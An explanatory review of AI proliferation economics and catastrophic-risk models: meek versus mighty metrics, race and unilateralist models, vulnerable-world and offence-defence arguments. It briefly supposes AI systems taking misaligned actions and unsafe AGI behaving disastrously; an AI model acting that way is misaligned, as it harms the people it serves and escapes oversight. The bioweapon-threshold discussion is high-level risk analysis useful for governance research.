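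Imagine two developers with the same initial compute, C₀. The poorer one's effective compute grows by a factor of a each year and the richer one's by a larger factor, b. A metric is meek if

P(b^t × C₀) − P(a^t × C₀) → 0 as t grows

for every C₀ and every pair of growth factors above 1. Any other metric of this kind is mighty. On a mighty metric the gap may widen forever or settle at a constant size, but it does not close.

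The first theorem is that every metric with an upper limit is meek. Let M be the lowest ceiling on the scores. Any score below M takes only a finite amount of compute to reach, and both developers' compute grows without limit, so both eventually pass it. Both scores therefore get arbitrarily close to M, and so to each other. The proof assumes that both developers are on the same curve, with the same ceiling, but it does not need the power law.

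For metrics with no ceiling, the long-run gap in performance between the leader and the follower is roughly what a developer gains by squaring its compute. This is because the leader's compute in the long run is roughly the follower's raised to the power ln b / ln a, which is 1.93 at the rates above and so close to a square.

The function log log C rises by the same amount, about 0.69, every time C is squared. If performance grows exactly like log log C, the gap settles at ln 1.93, or 0.66. If it grows more slowly, each squaring adds less performance than the one before, and the gap closes. If it grows faster, the gap widens. The second theorem makes this precise. A metric without a ceiling is meek if and only if P(C) / log log C tends to zero, provided that the gain from each squaring eventually moves in one direction.

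Hardly any metric worth measuring grows as slowly as log log C, which rises only from 3.8 to 4.5 as C goes from 10^20 operations to 10^40, far beyond any foreseeable budget. So in practice, we can usually classify a metric by whether it has a ceiling.

### One skill, two measures

Whether smaller developers seem to catch up with the leaders can depend on the opponent used to compare them, as an example from chess shows. In a standard model of competition, each player has a strength, and a player of strength x beats one of strength y with probability x / (x + y), ignoring draws. If the world champion has a strength of 1, a cheap engine 100 and an expensive engine 10,000, the cheap engine beats the champion 99% of the time and the expensive one 99.99%. The engines are nearly equal by this measure, but the expensive engine wins 99% of the games when they play each other.

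Studies of several board games have found that playing strength grows as a power of compute. Developers with more compute therefore keep their lead in strength, at least until play approaches perfection. But smaller developers catch up in win rate against a fixed opponent, because it can't exceed 100%. For example, a chess program running on a phone can beat the human world champion.

The same thing happens with work. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give a simple account of why horizons can grow so fast. If each step succeeds with probability p and any mistake ruins the task, the number of steps a model completes with probability s is

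H = ln(s) / ln(p)

If s, the chance of completing the whole task, is set at 50%, a model that gets 99% of steps right can manage a task of 69 steps, and one that gets 99.9% right can manage 693. As in Tucker and colleagues' example, an improvement of less than one percentage point makes a tenfold difference, here in the length of task a model can complete.

The formula assumes that the error rate stays constant and that models never correct themselves. Sinha and colleagues tested this by giving models a list of words, each with a number, and asking them to keep a running total as words came up. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first step but fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Having its earlier mistakes in the context made a model more likely to make others. Models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem. Larger models stayed accurate for much longer than small ones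 even when the first step was easy for both, so the advantage of scale does not depend on the formula.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, looked directly at how horizons change with compute. Within two families of models, LLaMA 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, a power law fitted fairly well, which would make the horizon mighty. But they inferred many of the horizons from other benchmarks, the curve levelled off somewhat among the largest models, and they do not call the evidence decisive. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), which reanalyses METR's data on 228 tasks, also stresses that a horizon depends on the particular tasks chosen.

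With those reservations, *Two AI Metrics Diverged* applies METR's figures to a leader and a fixed-budget follower that start with equal capabilities at GPT-4's release in March 2023. The leader's horizon doubles every seven months, and the follower follows the same path at about 55% of the speed. The paper's formulas give these results.

| Years after March 2023 | Leader's horizon | Follower's horizon | Leader's success on a one-hour task | Follower's success on a one-hour task |
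|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 1.1 hours | 22 minutes | 51% | 29% |
| 5 | 37 hours | 2.6 hours | 96% | 69% |
| 10 | 14,300 hours | 67 hours | 99.97% | 97.4% |

These numbers illustrate the mathematics and are not forecasts. A shorter doubling time would change the size of the gaps but not whether they widen or narrow. The follower would catch up between the fifth and tenth years for a programmer who checks the model's work every hour, but would fall far behind for a company that wants to hand over whole projects.

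Reliability works similarly. Engineers measure it in "nines", so 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three. If a model must get every token of a long answer right, its error rate is roughly proportional to its loss above the floor. With α at 0.155, halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much compute, and adding a nine takes 2.8 million times as much. The leader in the example gains a nine every 5.6 years and the follower every 10.9, so the difference in nines keeps growing while both accuracies approach 100%.

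The right measure depends on the consequences of failure. Suppose the damage from each misaligned action grows by 30% a year because people entrust more to models. If the follower's rate of such actions falls by 19% a year, as its error rate does in this example, its expected damage still rises by about 5% a year, even though its score on a safety benchmark would improve every year.

Some dangers depend mainly on whether a model passes a threshold. Once a model can reliably guide a novice through the key steps of making a biological weapon, extra skill may add little to the harm. A measure of this ability has a ceiling, so it is meek, and followers will eventually reach the threshold if their effective compute keeps growing, even if the leader keeps improving. Other features of misuse, such as how many targets an attacker can hit and how quickly, have no such limit.

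Contests that only the best model can win do not fit the framework. A metric scores a developer based on its own compute, but the winner of a contest depends on everyone's compute. If a government gives its only contract to the most accurate model, a model with 99.99% accuracy beats one with 99.98% and gets all the revenue. The accuracy gap can shrink towards zero without reducing the revenue gap. If luck also affects the result, we can use win rates, as in the chess example.

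### Where the argument could fail

The floor of 1.7 comes from models that learn to predict a fixed body of human text, part of which no model could predict. Developers now also use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successful attempts, and train on text written by other models. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson are unsure whether their argument holds under these methods, because a model could learn skills that no human text contains. If so, the calculated gap in loss may be irrelevant.

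The theorem about ceilings still holds despite this objection, since it is not stated in terms of loss. It is harder to tell whether the developers still share the same curve relating effective compute to scores. If the leader trains its models in elaborate simulated workplaces that a follower cannot obtain, equal effective compute will not produce equal scores, and the follower's ceiling may be lower.

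Secret methods raise the same problem. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used regression to separate how compute, release date and developer affected scores on a knowledge test. Between the first and last parts of that period, progress shared across developers cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5. But some developers were up to 61 times as efficient as others, so the assumption that everyone has the same methods is wrong.

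Secret methods do not necessarily protect the leaders. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute, and find that proprietary methods matter more for making small models cheaply. Microsoft had the largest estimated efficiency advantage, at about 60 times the efficiency of small developers, while OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the top scorer, was inefficient for an OpenAI model. A follower with good secret methods could catch up sooner than the proliferation model predicts.

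In the worst case, followers get cheaper chips but no new algorithms. The gap in loss would then peak at 0.55 after 5.8 years, nearly three times as high as before, and the follower would need 13 years to halve its distance from the loss floor. The follower would still converge with the leader on any measure with a shared ceiling, but so slowly that a regulator could hardly plan around it.

Small developers may be in something like this position even when everyone publishes, because some methods work better at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress since 2012 has produced a gain of about 3,360-fold at the compute levels of 2023. At 10^16 operations, the gain over a decade may have been only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain they attribute to hardware. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* argues that this only makes the leader's effective compute grow faster,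 which doesn't change the limit. That is true, but small developers would still take longer to catch up.

For policymakers, the long wait is the most serious weakness. A leader that spends $100 million today and increases its spending 3.57-fold a year would be spending $100 trillion in about eleven years, roughly the annual output of the world economy, so its growth must slow before then. If its spending levels off, the follower's loss converges sooner, but on a measure that rises with the logarithm of compute, the gap would stop widening without closing. Governments have to plan for the years before growth slows, and a theorem about the limit cannot predict what will happen in them.

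### The governance window and the two opposite lessons

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson call the period when the leaders are well ahead a "governance window". While it lasts, a regulator can deal with a few large companies instead of millions of users. Those companies can learn how powerful models behave and develop safety procedures before everyone has similar ones. The window is also dangerous because it lets a small group accumulate money and influence.

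Murray's *The rise of smaller 'meek models' could democratize AI systems* quotes Lynch advising companies to treat scale as "a short-term strategy" and think about what they can build before the advantage fades. Murray estimates that the advantage peaks at roughly five years, later than the 3.3 years the formula gives when α is 0.155. The difference matters to a legislature that takes three years to pass a law, because the earlier peak would come only a few months after the law passed.

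The 2025 paper suggests that faster investment might even improve safety, if a responsible developer used it to get further ahead and study dangerous systems before others had them. In the model, the leader gains this extra time by reaching each capability earlier, while the follower reaches it on the same date as before. In reality the follower might reach it earlier too, because a leader that spends more on compute may also discover better algorithms, a link that Whitfill and colleagues assume. Spending more would then give the rest of the world less time to prepare, even as it lengthened the leader's head start.

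If the performance that matters is very high, the main worry is concentration of power. Companies or states that can keep increasing their spending will retain capabilities that nobody else has, and can decide who uses them and on what terms. Competition policy and public oversight of those few organisations become more important with time. Controls on compute could also hold a rival back while the controls last.

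If smaller developers do catch up, those controls only delay access. Compute thresholds also become less effective as costs fall, so Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson suggest regulating data, algorithms and research breakthroughs instead. This would be difficult, since knowledge is easier to copy than a data centre. Wide access also benefits people who could never have afforded a leading model, and a regulator would have to weigh those benefits against the risk of misuse.

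The type of metric also affects how long the leaders will want to keep spending. Outspending rivals gives a company a lasting advantage on a mighty metric but only a temporary one on a meek metric, so investors have less reason to fund the next increase when the metric is meek. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* therefore recommends studying how AI revenue grows with compute, since revenue shows what customers will pay for better performance.

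A government may face both situations at once. Help with a known biological protocol could become available to almost anyone while a few companies keep the only systems able to run a year-long research project. Once the protocol help has spread, restricting the largest developers would do little to contain it, and preparing the public for widespread access would do little about the systems that only a few companies have.

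## How danger grows with the number of actors

Once a capability has spread beyond a few companies, a government needs to know how much more dangerous a million holders are than a thousand. Researchers have modelled three ways in which having many actors can create danger. Someone may deliberately misuse the capability, which becomes more likely as the number of holders grows. Well-meaning holders may disagree about whether a release is wise, in which case the most optimistic one goes ahead. Developers racing to be first may also neglect safety. Each problem has a different remedy, and in one version of the racing model extra competitors make a disaster less likely, though people often merge all three into the claim that more actors mean more risk.

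### Independent chances of misuse

Suppose that each of n actors has the same probability p of causing a disaster in a given year, and that what one does has no bearing on the others. A single actor causes no disaster with probability 1 − p, and all n cause none with probability (1 − p)^n, so

P(at least one disaster) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is one in a million, a thousand actors produce a yearly risk of 0.1% and a million produce a risk of 63%. The risk rises almost in proportion to the number of actors at first, then flattens because it can't exceed 100%.

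The benefit of restricting access therefore depends on how many actors already have it. Cutting the number from 1,000 to 500 halves the risk, from 0.1% to 0.05%. Cutting it from 5 million to 2.5 million lowers the risk only from 99.3% to 91.8%, and a government would have to exclude about 98% of the 5 million to bring the risk down to 10%.

This is a strong argument for acting early, but only if even a single disaster would be unacceptable. When society can recover from each incident, the expected number of incidents, p × n, matters more. Halving the number of actors from five million reduces it from 5 a year to 2.5. A restriction that hardly changes the chance of at least one serious data theft may still prevent half of the thefts.

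*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) extends the same reasoning over time to estimate how long a civilisation lasts once biotechnology gives thousands or millions of people the power to end it. If E people have that power and each uses it with probability P a year, the chance of surviving y years is (1 − P)^(Ey). The median survival time is about ln 2/(EP), or 0.7/(EP), years. The table uses a P of one in a million.

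| People with the power | Risk in one year | Median survival |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 700 years |
| 10,000 | 1% | 70 years |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 7 years |
| 1 million | 63% | 8 months |
| 5 million | 99.3% | 7 weeks |

Halving the number of people doubles the median survival time in every row, but in the last row that adds only seven weeks. For a 90% chance of lasting a century, no more than about 1,050 people could have the power. Even with that limit, the chance of survival keeps falling towards zero as the centuries pass, so to last indefinitely a civilisation would have to keep lowering E or P.

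### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers whether a future technology could put the world in the lower rows of that table. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom attributes this to luck, and we have no way to put a ball back once it is drawn.

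Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. Making a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines instead that anyone could have made one from glass, metal and a battery. Szilard could have kept quiet, but other physicists would eventually have had the same idea. Closing physics departments would have made people wonder why, and a government that tried to confiscate all glass would have missed some. In this scenario, many cities would be destroyed even if the authorities responded with constant surveillance and harsh punishment.

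For technologies like this, which put mass destruction within reach of individuals or small groups, the argument has four premises:

Premise 1: If technological development continues, people will at some point discover a very destructive technology that is easy to use.

Premise 2: States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes.

Premise 3: No reliable mechanism exists for solving global coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake.

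Premise 4: People's motives vary widely, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Conclusion: Unless one of these conditions changes, the devastation of civilisation is extremely likely.

Bostrom calls the last three premises together the "semi-anarchic default condition", and the people in the fourth the "apocalyptic residual". He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the urn contains no black ball, though he doesn't claim to have shown that it contains one.

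A technology can threaten civilisation without being extremely easy to use if each use does enough damage. If five semi-skilled people could build a bulky bomb of a few kilotons in a year, Bostrom thinks most cities would probably escape destruction. If the same team could instead produce a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, he expects civilisation to be destroyed within a few years, because groups such as Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda have already sought biological and nuclear weapons.

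Persuading some would-be attackers to change their minds would achieve little. Bostrom estimates that halving their number, which he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%. This is because we don't know how destructive the technology will be, and therefore how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation. Suppose the number needed could be anything from 1 to 1,000, with each tenfold range equally likely, and that 1,000 people would attack. Halving the number of attackers would prevent devastation only if the number needed is between 500 and 1,000, which has a probability of about 10%. If the number needed could instead be anything from 1 to a million, and a million people would attack, halving them would help in only about 5% of cases.

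Bostrom therefore looks to the second and third premises. He describes a system in which everybody wears a device with cameras and microphones, AI classifies what they are doing, and officers intervene when something looks suspicious. He calculates that it would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. He deliberately leaves aside most of the objections to such a system, so the paper is not an argument for building it. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world increasingly vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too heavily on governance.

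Less drastic measures would work for some technologies, at least for a while. A dangerous new biological technique might at first require specialised equipment that only certain laboratories have. Screening the people who work there could reduce the risk for several years. A few closely monitored companies could also make DNA to order, so that nobody else needed a synthesis machine. Both measures keep the number of actors small while other protections are developed.

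A small n does not guarantee safety, however. Bostrom also considers a world in which the nuclear power that strikes first survives almost unharmed. Only a few states can strike, but their fear of each other gives each a strong reason to do so. If two states each have a yearly p of 10%, the total yearly risk is 19%, about the same as for 210,000 people who each have a p of one in a million.

### Who could cause a disaster

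The usual objection to these models is that few people with access to a capability also have the motive, the skill and the materials for an attack. Sotos partly allows for this with a "full stack" condition, under which E counts only those who have everything an attack requires. Counting everyone with access to an AI model would greatly exaggerate the danger.

Suppose, for illustration, that one in 10,000 people with access would want to carry out a mass-casualty attack in a given year, that one in 100 of those has the skill, and that one in 100 of the skilled can get the materials. Then p, the chance that any one person with access carries out an attack that year, is one in 100 million, and a million people with access produce a yearly risk of only 1%.

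The reply is correct for the factors it assumes, but AI might change them. If a model raises the share of would-be attackers with enough skill from 1% to 50%, p becomes 50 times as large and the yearly risk rises to 39%. Controls on materials would offset some of this increase. The factors may also depend on each other. A determined group can spend years learning and recruiting, so committed attackers may be more skilled than average. But people who are angry or delusional enough to want a massacre may be worse than average at a long technical project.

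Assuming that everybody has the same p makes little difference to the total risk, because when each probability is small, the chance of at least one disaster depends almost entirely on their sum. If a million people each have a p of one in a million, the risk is 63%. It is also 63% if a thousand of them have a p of one in a thousand and the rest are harmless.

In the mixed population, excluding half the people at random lowers the risk to 39%, while excluding the dangerous thousand removes it. This is the argument for vetting customers, as Anthropic and OpenAI do for their strongest cyber models. Vetting works only if it can identify the dangerous people and they have no adequate substitute for the model.

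Independence is the weakest assumption, partly because nobody knows p, and any error in the estimate applies to every actor at once. If p is equally likely to be zero or two in a million, its average is still one in a million. But a million actors produce a risk of 43%, compared with 63% if p were known to be one in a million, and five million produce 50%, compared with 99.3%. Adding actors cannot push the risk above 50%, because there is a 50% chance that p is zero and no actor would ever attack.

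Actors can also influence each other. Bostrom expects one successful attack to give others the idea, which would raise p after the first disaster, but an attack might also prompt governments to tighten controls, which would lower it. The formula also leaves out defenders, who could stop most attempts or very few, depending on the technology. It is therefore better suited to comparing policies than to predicting when a disaster will happen. It does show that when millions of people have the capability, the total risk can be high even if each person is very unlikely to use it.

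### The unilateralist's curse

Danger can grow with the number of actors even when none of them intends harm. Suppose several companies have each trained a model whose weights they could publish, and publishing would do more harm than good. Each company studies the question honestly and publishes only if it expects a net benefit. If each independently has a 5% chance of getting this wrong, the chance that at least one publishes is 23% with five companies and 64% with twenty.

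Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named the problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. It resembles the winner's curse at auctions, where the buyer is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. As Armstrong (2016) points out in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, everybody else at the auction thought the item was worth less. Similarly, a company about to publish what its rivals have all withheld should ask whether those rivals know something it doesn't.

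In the model, an action has a true value V, which may be negative. Each actor's estimate is V plus a random error that averages zero. An actor goes ahead if its estimate is positive. In the table, the errors are normally distributed and V is in standard deviations of the error, so −1 means the harm is as large as a typical error in judging it.

| True value of the release | One developer releases | At least one of five | At least one of twenty |
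|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| −0.5 | 31% | 84% | 99.9% |
| −1 | 16% | 58% | 97% |
| −1.64 | 5% | 23% | 64% |
| −3 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 2.7% |

The curse is strongest in borderline cases. At least one of twenty companies will almost certainly publish a slightly harmful model, but probably none will publish a terrible one. That is reassuring if catastrophic releases are easy to recognise in advance, but much less so if the evidence about them is poor, because larger errors in judging harm make even a very harmful release more likely.

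Real examples are harder to judge. In 1859 Thomas Austin released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia, reportedly saying they "could do little harm". Many others could have done the same but hadn't. Within years the rabbits were a national pest. In the late 1970s, staff at the magazine *The Progressive* worked out the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb and published it. Four governments are thought to have known it already, and all had kept it secret. The staff believed open debate was worth the risk of helping other countries build the bomb, and Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too early to say whether they were wrong.

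"The Unilateralist's Curse" proposes a "principle of conformity", under which anyone who could act alone for the common good should become less willing to do so, by enough that the group as a whole no longer acts too often. One way to achieve this is to share evidence and discuss it before anyone acts, but discussion may not produce agreement, and sharing the information is sometimes itself dangerous. Other ways involve deferring to the rest of the group.

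An actor can also follow the principle without consulting the others, by requiring a larger expected benefit before it acts. In one example, the values of possible actions are spread around zero with the same standard deviation as the errors in the actors' estimates. A lone actor should go ahead whenever its estimate is above zero. Two actors should each require an estimate above 0.54, and four should each require one above 1.

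With four developers, the higher requirement lowers the chance of releasing a model with a true value of −1 from 50% to 9%. It also lowers the chance of releasing a beneficial model with a value of 0.5 from 99% to 77%. Developers would have to know roughly how many others could release a similar model, which is difficult when companies keep their research secret.

The same problem appears in reverse when anyone can block an action. If five committees must all approve a beneficial release and each has a 5% chance of wrongly refusing, the release fails 23% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues cite the United Nations Security Council veto as an example. A government that responded to the curse by requiring unanimous consent would get too few releases instead of too many.

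*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* disputes the principle on historical grounds, noting that Bostrom and colleagues concede that past experience does not clearly support it. The objection is serious because the model assumes that estimates are right on average. When most of a group shares a bias, such as a company's interest in keeping a profitable model private, the lone dissenter may be right.

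Shared evidence weakens the curse too. If twenty developers rely on the same safety tests and all err together or not at all, the chance of a harmful release is 5% instead of 64%. Real developers probably fall somewhere in between.

For AI, the unilateralist's curse and deliberate misuse reinforce each other. If one company publishes its model's weights by mistake, everyone who can run the model gets it, including people who would misuse it. Twenty developers can thus give rise to a million users. Coordinating the developers would be far easier than policing the users, even though all the malicious actors are among the users.

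### Racing to be first

Neither model so far includes competition. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes teams that compete to build the first powerful AI and can go faster by skimping on safety.

Each of n teams has a skill level c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

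The parameter μ sets the importance of skill relative to risk-taking. Abandoning all precautions raises a team's score by 1 point. If μ is 10, differences in skill can be worth up to 10 points, so abandoning precautions rarely changes who wins. If μ is close to zero, the winner depends almost entirely on precautions, so every team abandons them.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing its own. The simplest case is when nobody knows anyone's skill, including their own. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the gain is εse/μ. The cost is an extra probability ε of disaster if the team would have won anyway, which happens with probability 1/n. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

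s = μ/(en)

or 1 if that is smaller. With more teams, each is less likely to win and so less likely to suffer from its own recklessness, which makes recklessness more attractive.

When each team knows only its own skill x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1, so weak teams take risks that strong ones do not. When every team's skill is public, the best team wins, and it chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the second-best team, divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. If it were any more careful, the second team would gain by cutting its own precautions enough to win. When e is 1, a lead of 0.3 leaves a 70% risk of disaster, while a lead of 1.5 leaves none.

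The following table gives the probability of disaster at an e of 1, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Weight of skill, μ | Teams | Nobody knows any skill | Each team knows its own | All skills are public |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 4 | 2 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 4 | 5 | 20% | 33% | 45% |
| 10 | 2 | 0% | 1.3% | 10% |
| 10 | 5 | 0% | 0.5% | 22% |

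Extra teams usually increase the danger, except when teams know only their own skill and skill matters a lot. At a μ of 10, five teams are safer than two, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. With these values, five teams become safer than two once μ exceeds about 7.3.

Surprisingly, the race is safest when no team knows any team's skill, including its own. A leader that can see a rival close behind has to take risks to stay ahead, which Armstrong and colleagues call a curse of too much information. However, when enmity and the importance of skill are both low, publishing every team's skill can be safer than letting each team know only its own.

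Enmity can matter more than the number of teams. When five teams know only their own skill and μ is 4, merging them into two lowers the risk from 33% to 8%, while keeping all five but halving their enmity lowers it to 4%. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and forming joint projects, some of which would reduce both enmity and the number of teams. They also suggest steering research towards methods that offer little reward for cutting corners.

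The percentages themselves have no predictive value, since nobody knows how to measure μ or e for real companies. The game also happens all at once, so teams never see a rival speed up or get a chance to slow down in return.

### Races with rivals who respond

Later race models revise the lesson about information. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states competing over a dangerous military technology. When capabilities are revealed, states that discover they are far apart in capability compete less, and states that discover they are close compete harder. Whether publishing test results makes a race safer therefore depends on how close the competitors are. Races are also usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly increases the chance of winning.

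Hostility also affects how the state in second place, the laggard, behaves. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, does not use a risky technology until it catches up with the leader. A more hostile laggard may use it sooner. *The IAEA Solution* considers a bargain in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When leadership is very valuable, the bargain works only if the gap between the two states is neither too small nor too large.

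Secrecy looks worse in models where firms race over a long period and can respond to each other. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. Racing forever can be an equilibrium when the risk is low, but not when it is high. Hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain, because a firm has less reason to hold back if it can't tell whether its rival is doing so.

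*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models this problem by assuming that a company's internal capabilities become visible only some time after it develops them. With a six-month delay, a company could break an agreement for half a year before its rivals noticed. Information therefore seems able to provoke a race between close competitors, but also necessary for agreements to slow down. The second role matters more to a government trying to enforce such an agreement.

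Later work mostly agrees with Armstrong and colleagues about the number of developers. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* summarises a 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which dividing the same total resources among more firms shifts those resources towards speed. In the paper's own model, a company is reluctant to slow down for three reasons: it discounts the future, it does not bear all the harm a disaster would cause, and it may lose the contest. Merging all the companies into one would remove only the last reason, so a monopolist could still go too fast.

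Most of these results are mathematical, and there is little direct evidence on how people behave in such a race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) provides some. Its experiment builds on an earlier family of models, also used in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020). In these models, two teams repeatedly choose between safe and unsafe development, and a team that skips more precautions runs a higher risk of losing everything it has gained.

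In the experiment, 338 people played in pairs. In each round, safe development moved a player forward 1 step, while unsafe development moved them 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices also increased the player's own risk of a setback after winning or drawing, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. After five rounds, the game had a 20% chance of ending each round.

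Fernández Domingos and Han found no difference in how safely the 60% and 90% groups played, though they had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was higher. A player's general attitude to risk did not predict unsafe choices either, but the opponent's behaviour did. In the fullest analyses, the odds of an unsafe choice were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high after the opponent had made one. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, though this result was statistically significant in only some of the analyses.

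These findings came from exploratory analysis after the original predictions failed, so other researchers should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on them. Still, they suggest that warning developers about the danger may achieve less than assuring them that their rivals are being careful. Every race had exactly two players, so the experiment could not show whether people would behave worse with more. The setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI disaster would hurt everyone.

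### The worst, average or best system

In a race, the outcome depends on the safety of the winner's system, but once several developers have built powerful systems, it may depend on the safety of any one of them. Suppose ten developers each build a system, and each system independently has a 10% chance of behaving disastrously. If a single bad system is enough to cause catastrophe, the probability of catastrophe is 65%. If a single good system can protect everyone, catastrophe requires all ten to fail, which has a probability of one in ten billion. If each bad system does limited harm in proportion to its use, about 10% of total activity is harmful on average, however many developers there are.

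Adding developers therefore raises the risk in the first case, lowers it in the second and doesn't change it in the third. The one-in-ten-billion figure holds only if the developers' systems fail independently. But developers use similar methods and often copy each other, so a flaw in one system is likely to appear in the rest. If all ten fail or succeed together, the probability of catastrophe is 10% in both the first and second cases, the same as with one developer.

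In *AGI in a vulnerable world* (2020), Bergal worries that a very large number of people might be able to build an unsafe AGI before anyone can build a safe one. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Bergal's scenario is more likely if safety is much harder to achieve than capability, if progress depends more on software than on compute, and if organisations are bad at keeping their software secret. Rapid growth in the compute available to individuals would add to the danger.

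She based this on the situation in 2020, when smaller teams were reproducing the leaders' results with far fewer resources. Open models now follow the best closed ones within months, which fits her concern about secrecy. But the companies behind them still spend heavily, so it is less clear that individuals will soon be able to build such systems.

Bergal also describes a scenario in which someone builds a safe AGI first, but it can't protect the world from the unsafe ones that follow. The best system decides the outcome only if it arrives early enough, can stop the others, and has an owner willing to use it that way. Such a system would give one developer or government enormous power over everyone else.

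How danger grows with the number of actors probably depends on the capability. A fraudulent email does limited harm, so the average behaviour of widely used models matters most. If a pathogen can spread on its own, the total harm could depend mainly on the worst user. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* notes that once almost everyone has a capability, regulation may need many actors to comply, or enforcement through the hardware itself, which would require new technology and considerable political will. Kembery points out that regulators have so far avoided most of this work because large data centres are expensive, which keeps the number of leading developers small.

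## Whether spread favours attack or defence

Most people who gain a capability are not attackers, and some run the hospitals, banks and software companies that attackers target. If an AI model helps these defenders more than it helps attackers, its spread could reduce harm even though more people would be able to cause harm.

### Three meanings of the balance

The offence-defence balance is how easy attacking is compared with defending. The idea comes from the study of war, and people use it to mean at least three things: the relative cost of attack and defence, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the total harm that attacks do.

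Glaser and Kaufmann's *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* defines the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If it takes $3 million of attacking forces to overcome $1 million of defences, the ratio is 3.

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, define a function F(A, D) as the attacker's expected success when the attacker invests A and the defender invests D. Success can be a probability, an area of land or a number of usable software flaws. If we fix the success the attacker wants, the function gives the cost ratio. If we fix the ratio of the two budgets, it gives the attacker's expected success. Both results can change as the budgets grow, so a technology may not always favour the same side.

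Total harm also depends on the number of attacks and the damage each does. Suppose better filters cut the success rate of fraud attempts from 10% to 5%, but AI lets criminals make four times as many attempts. The number of successful frauds would then double.

Harm can also fall as attack gets easier. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They are best off when defence has a large advantage. They are worst off when offence has a moderate advantage, because they must arm heavily to deter each other and any war is large. When offence has a large advantage, war is likely but tends to be shorter and cheaper. This result depends on states spending on arms to deter each other, so it has little bearing on criminals who attack targets such as hospitals, which cannot deter them by threatening to retaliate.

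### Why more effort helps attackers first

Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each find any given flaw with probability x. Neither side's discoveries affect the other's, and defenders immediately repair whatever they find. Attackers can then use only the flaws that they have found and the defenders have missed, which on average number

100 × x × (1 − x)

| Chance of finding each flaw, x | Found by attackers | Also found by defenders | Found only by attackers | Chance that attackers have at least one |
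|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 9 | 99.99% |
| 0.5 | 50 | 25 | 25 | over 99.99% |
| 0.9 | 90 | 81 | 9 | 99.99% |
| 0.99 | 99 | 98 | 1 | 63% |
| 0.999 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 0.1 | 9.5% |

When attackers and defenders both search very little for flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so extra effort by both mostly gives attackers new flaws to exploit. Once defenders find more than half of the flaws, further effort by both sides leaves attackers with fewer to exploit. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

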